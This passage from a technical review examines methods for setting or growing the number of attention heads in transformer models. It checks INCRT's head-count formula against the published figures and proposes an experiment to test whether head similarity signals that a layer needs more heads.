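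The estimate of how many heads to use comes from DistilBERT and Wikipedia text, so it would be the same for a model of width 128 and one of width 7,168. The paper that gives this estimate also proposes a sweep from about 4 to 16 heads. The sweep would show where accuracy starts to fall, but it would need to include models of different widths.

### Adding a head without changing the output

Another approach starts with few heads and adds more during training. A new head with random matrices would write noise into the residual stream and damage what the model has already learned. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*, avoid this by multiplying the new head's output by a mask $m$:

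$$x_i+\sum_h o_i^{h}+m\,o_i^{\text{new}}$$

The mask starts at 0, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and then rises steadily to 1. In most experiments this took 5,000 training steps. In a small test on BERT-large, 500 steps worked as well as 1,000, with a training loss of 3.23, compared with 3.36 for switching the new parts on at once.

Yao and colleagues grew BERT-large from 12 heads per layer to 16, and also increased its width, its feedforward networks and its number of layers. Training took 32 hours instead of 71, and the average score on GLUE rose from 82.2 to 83.2. Most of the speedup probably came from training with a quarter or half of the layers for much of the run. Yao and colleagues set the final number of heads in advance, so their method provides a safe way to add heads but no way to tell when a model needs them.

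The same effect is possible without a mask if the new head's output matrix $W_O$ starts at zero. In *SoftModel* (2026), Xie explains that this delays learning in the query, key and value matrices by one training step. Their training signal has to pass back through $W_O$, so none of it reaches them while $W_O$ is zero. Only $W_O$ changes in the first step, which lets the signal through in the second. If the value matrix also started at zero, neither it nor $W_O$ would ever learn, because each would block the other's signal.

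Widening an existing head requires another precaution because the softmax formula divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Going from 16 entries to 32 would shrink all the old scores by 29 percent, so Xie builds the original divisor into the head's weights.

### INCRT: adding heads until a threshold is met

In *INCRT*, Cirrincione (2026) proposes a rule for when to add a head. Training starts with one head, and the method measures how much directional structure in the data the existing heads have not captured.

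Directional here means that attention differs between the two directions of a pair. Suppose the score from *cats* to *chase* is 4 and the score from *chase* to *cats* is 0. Both scores can be split into a shared part of 2 and a directional part, which is +2 one way and −2 the other. For the whole head, the directional part of the query-key product $M=W_QW_K^\top$ is $M_a=(M-M^\top)/2$. INCRT averages $M_a$ over the heads and computes

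$$A=P\;\frac{X^\top X\,M_a+M_a^\top X^\top X}{2}\;P$$

where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors and $P$ removes the directions that existing heads already cover. The overall size of $A$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the uncaptured directional energy $\Gamma$. The largest eigenvalue of $A$ measures its strongest remaining direction. When this eigenvalue exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and at least 200 steps have passed since the last addition, INCRT adds a head along that direction. (A second condition concerns the smallest eigenvalue.) It removes heads whose own energy falls close to zero. The rule does not count the shared part of attention, so it could overlook a need for heads that link repeated words, for example.

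Cirrincione also derives a formula for the final number of heads:

$$K=\kappa^2\,\ln\frac{\Gamma_0}{\theta}$$

Here $\Gamma_0$ is the initial energy, and $\kappa$ is $\Gamma_0$ divided by the least energy that a head captures when INCRT adds it. All the main experiments set $\theta$ to $0.4\,\Gamma_0$, so the logarithm should always be ln 2.5, or 0.916. The table compares the formula's result with the published figures. In the first three rows, the task is to classify variants of the COVID-19 virus, and the two rows for real sequences use different versions of the method.

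| Task | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2 \times 0.916$ | Published prediction | Heads in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences | 9.1 | 76 | 191 | 191 |
| Real sequences, full method | 11.91 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Real sequences, simpler method | 11.957 | 131 | 131 | 131 |
| SST-2 | 12.44 | 142 | 160 | 142 |

Cirrincione's prediction of 191 heads for the synthetic task is wrong by the paper's own formula. The calculation multiplies by ln 10, which would be correct for a threshold of 0.1. With the stated threshold the formula gives 76, so the model grew two and a half times as many heads as the formula predicts. Cirrincione attributes the lower count on the real sequences to their larger starting energy, but that energy cancels out of the logarithm because the threshold is a fixed fraction of it.

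The other rows agree with the formula suspiciously well. Cirrincione states that $\kappa$ comes from the first batch of data, before any heads grow. Yet the two versions of the method have slightly different values of $\kappa$ on the same sequences, and this is exactly the difference that makes the formula give 130 and 131. On SST-2, the listed value of 12.44 reproduces the observed 142 heads, while the prediction of 160 comes from a different value, 13.2, which appears only in the text. One would expect this pattern if someone had calculated $\kappa$ from the final head counts, in which case the agreement would not be evidence for the formula. Publishing the values of $\kappa$ before training would settle the question.

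A test with other thresholds on the synthetic task has the same problem:

| Threshold, as a share of $\Gamma_0$ | Formula with $\kappa=9.1$ | Published prediction | Heads in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 133 | 239 | 231 |
| 0.4 | 76 | 191 | 191 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 143 | 150 |

The published predictions fall in equal steps of 48, which a logarithm cannot produce. The observed counts also fall in nearly equal steps, so they don't support the formula either.

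The proof that growth must stop is also hard to reconcile with the 190 heads that INCRT added on the synthetic task. Each new head removes a direction whose eigenvalue is above the threshold, which lowers the squared energy by at least $\theta^2$, or 16 percent of its starting value. Six additions would leave at most 4 percent, too little to trigger a seventh. INCRT could add more heads only if training kept restoring the energy, but Cirrincione describes the energy's decline on that task as smooth and monotone.

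INCRT also added more heads than the synthetic task required. Cirrincione trained ordinary single-layer models with a fixed number of heads on the task, and every one with 32 heads or more reached 100 percent accuracy. INCRT grew to 191 heads and reached 99.47 percent. Cirrincione calls INCRT's final models minimal and sufficient, but acknowledges that this refers to the energy threshold and not to accuracy.

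On SST-2, INCRT reached 76.15 percent with 142 heads. A model that had 142 heads from the start reached 77.18, and one with 160 heads reached 74.66, so adding heads gradually had no clear benefit. Boya and colleagues' model, also trained from scratch, scored 82.13 on the same sentences with 40 heads across four layers and less than a sixth of the parameters. INCRT has only one layer and omits the feedforward networks and position information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of head count. Still, INCRT's lower score probably isn't due to having too few heads.

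### Variants of INCRT

*DDCL-INCRT* (Cirrincione, 2026) keeps the growth rule but replaces the feedforward network with learned prototype vectors. It proves, under a long list of assumptions, that the resulting set of heads is the smallest sufficient one and does not depend on the random starting point. The paper is theoretical and is not meant to show competitive performance.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini's *Runtime-Incremental Transformer for Reinforcement-Learning-Based Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a more informative variant, which controls a simulated two-joint robot arm. The method measures the effective rank of recent inputs, the number of directions needed to account for 95 percent of their variation. It adds a head if the rank exceeds the current number of heads by more than 10 percent for several checks in a row, and removes a head that contributes less than 0.1 percent of the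 layer's output.

The arm has hidden friction that changes with its past movement, and the researchers varied how long past movement affects it. All 30 main runs grew to the maximum of 8 heads on nearly the same schedule, even though harder versions of the task should have produced more heads than easier ones. The method never removed a head. The table shows how much the controller reduced tracking error, compared with a standard controller, for different maximum numbers of heads.

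| Maximum number of heads | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error | 57% | 49% | 51% | 44% |

The confidence intervals overlap, so 2 heads may not be better than 16, but nothing here suggests that the arm needed more than 2. In this design the width equals the maximum number of heads times the head size, so changing the maximum also changes the width or the head size. Cirrincione and Fagiolini conclude that the method does not fit the number of heads to the task. They think it helps because training begins with a simpler model. Adding heads faster or slower gave worse average results, as they expected from this explanation.

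Both this method and Boya and colleagues' estimate assume that a layer needs about one head per direction in its input. The robot arm case is evidence against that assumption, because 2 heads would have been enough but the rank indicated a need for many more.

### If all the heads differ, should a model have more?

The corresponding rule for head similarity is that if a layer's heads are all different, it needs more of them. Four layers with two heads each show why this doesn't follow:

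| What the two heads do | What the task needs | Similarity | Would a third head help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word; object's verb | Both of these | Low | No |
| Previous word; object's verb | Both, and the subject's verb | Low | Yes |
| Previous word; previous word | Previous word | High | No |
| Previous word; previous word | Previous word and object's verb | High | Perhaps, unless further training changes one of the two |

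The first two layers have the same heads, so their similarity scores are the same, but only one of the layers lacks something. Comparing existing heads can't show which one, because that depends on the task. Low similarity shows only that the heads are not copies of one another.

A developer following the similarity rule might also never stop adding heads. When Yun and Ro retrained their image classifier with six heads per layer instead of three, the maps in the later layers became less similar. Under the rule, this would have been a reason to add still more heads, although each one was already half its former size. With a fixed width, the layer would reach the low-rank bottleneck long before the heads began to look alike.

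Xie uses a related signal, based on how evenly the heads contribute to the layer's output. Let $p_h$ be head $h$'s share of the layer's total output energy. The usual participation ratio, $1/\sum_h p_h^2$, is 4 when four heads contribute equally and about 1.9 when their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Xie's system proposes a new head when the ratio is at least 90 percent of the number of heads, and a larger head when one head stands out as unstable. It then trains the enlarged model briefly and keeps the change only if the model does better on held-out data.

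That last step makes the method much safer than the rule, because a poor signal only wastes a trial. Xie had predicted that growth would track the difficulty of the task, but the experiments refuted this for models that started with enough capacity, which growth neither helped nor harmed. Among five models that started too small, the system accepted growth in two, and their errors fell by 35 and 64 percent. It rejected growth in the other three because the brief training made the enlarged model worse. All these attempts widened existing heads in single-layer models with a width of at most 64, so they don't show whether busy heads are a good reason to add more heads.

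A direct test of the similarity rule would start from a partly trained model, such as BERT-base, and measure how similar the heads in each layer are in both their attention maps and their outputs. The researcher would then continue training several copies of the model. One copy would stay unchanged. Some would each get one extra head of size 64 in a single layer, with its output matrix initialized to zero. For comparison, others would each get 128 extra units in the same layer's feedforward network instead, which adds as many parameters as the head, apart from biases. Testing all 12 layers with five seeds would take 120 short runs, plus five with nothing added.

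If the rule is right, the extra head should outperform the extra feedforward units by the widest margin in the layers whose heads differ most. If the advantage is unrelated to similarity, or if the feedforward units help just as much, low similarity is no reason to add a head. The comparison with feedforward units is needed because almost any added parameters can lower the loss a little.
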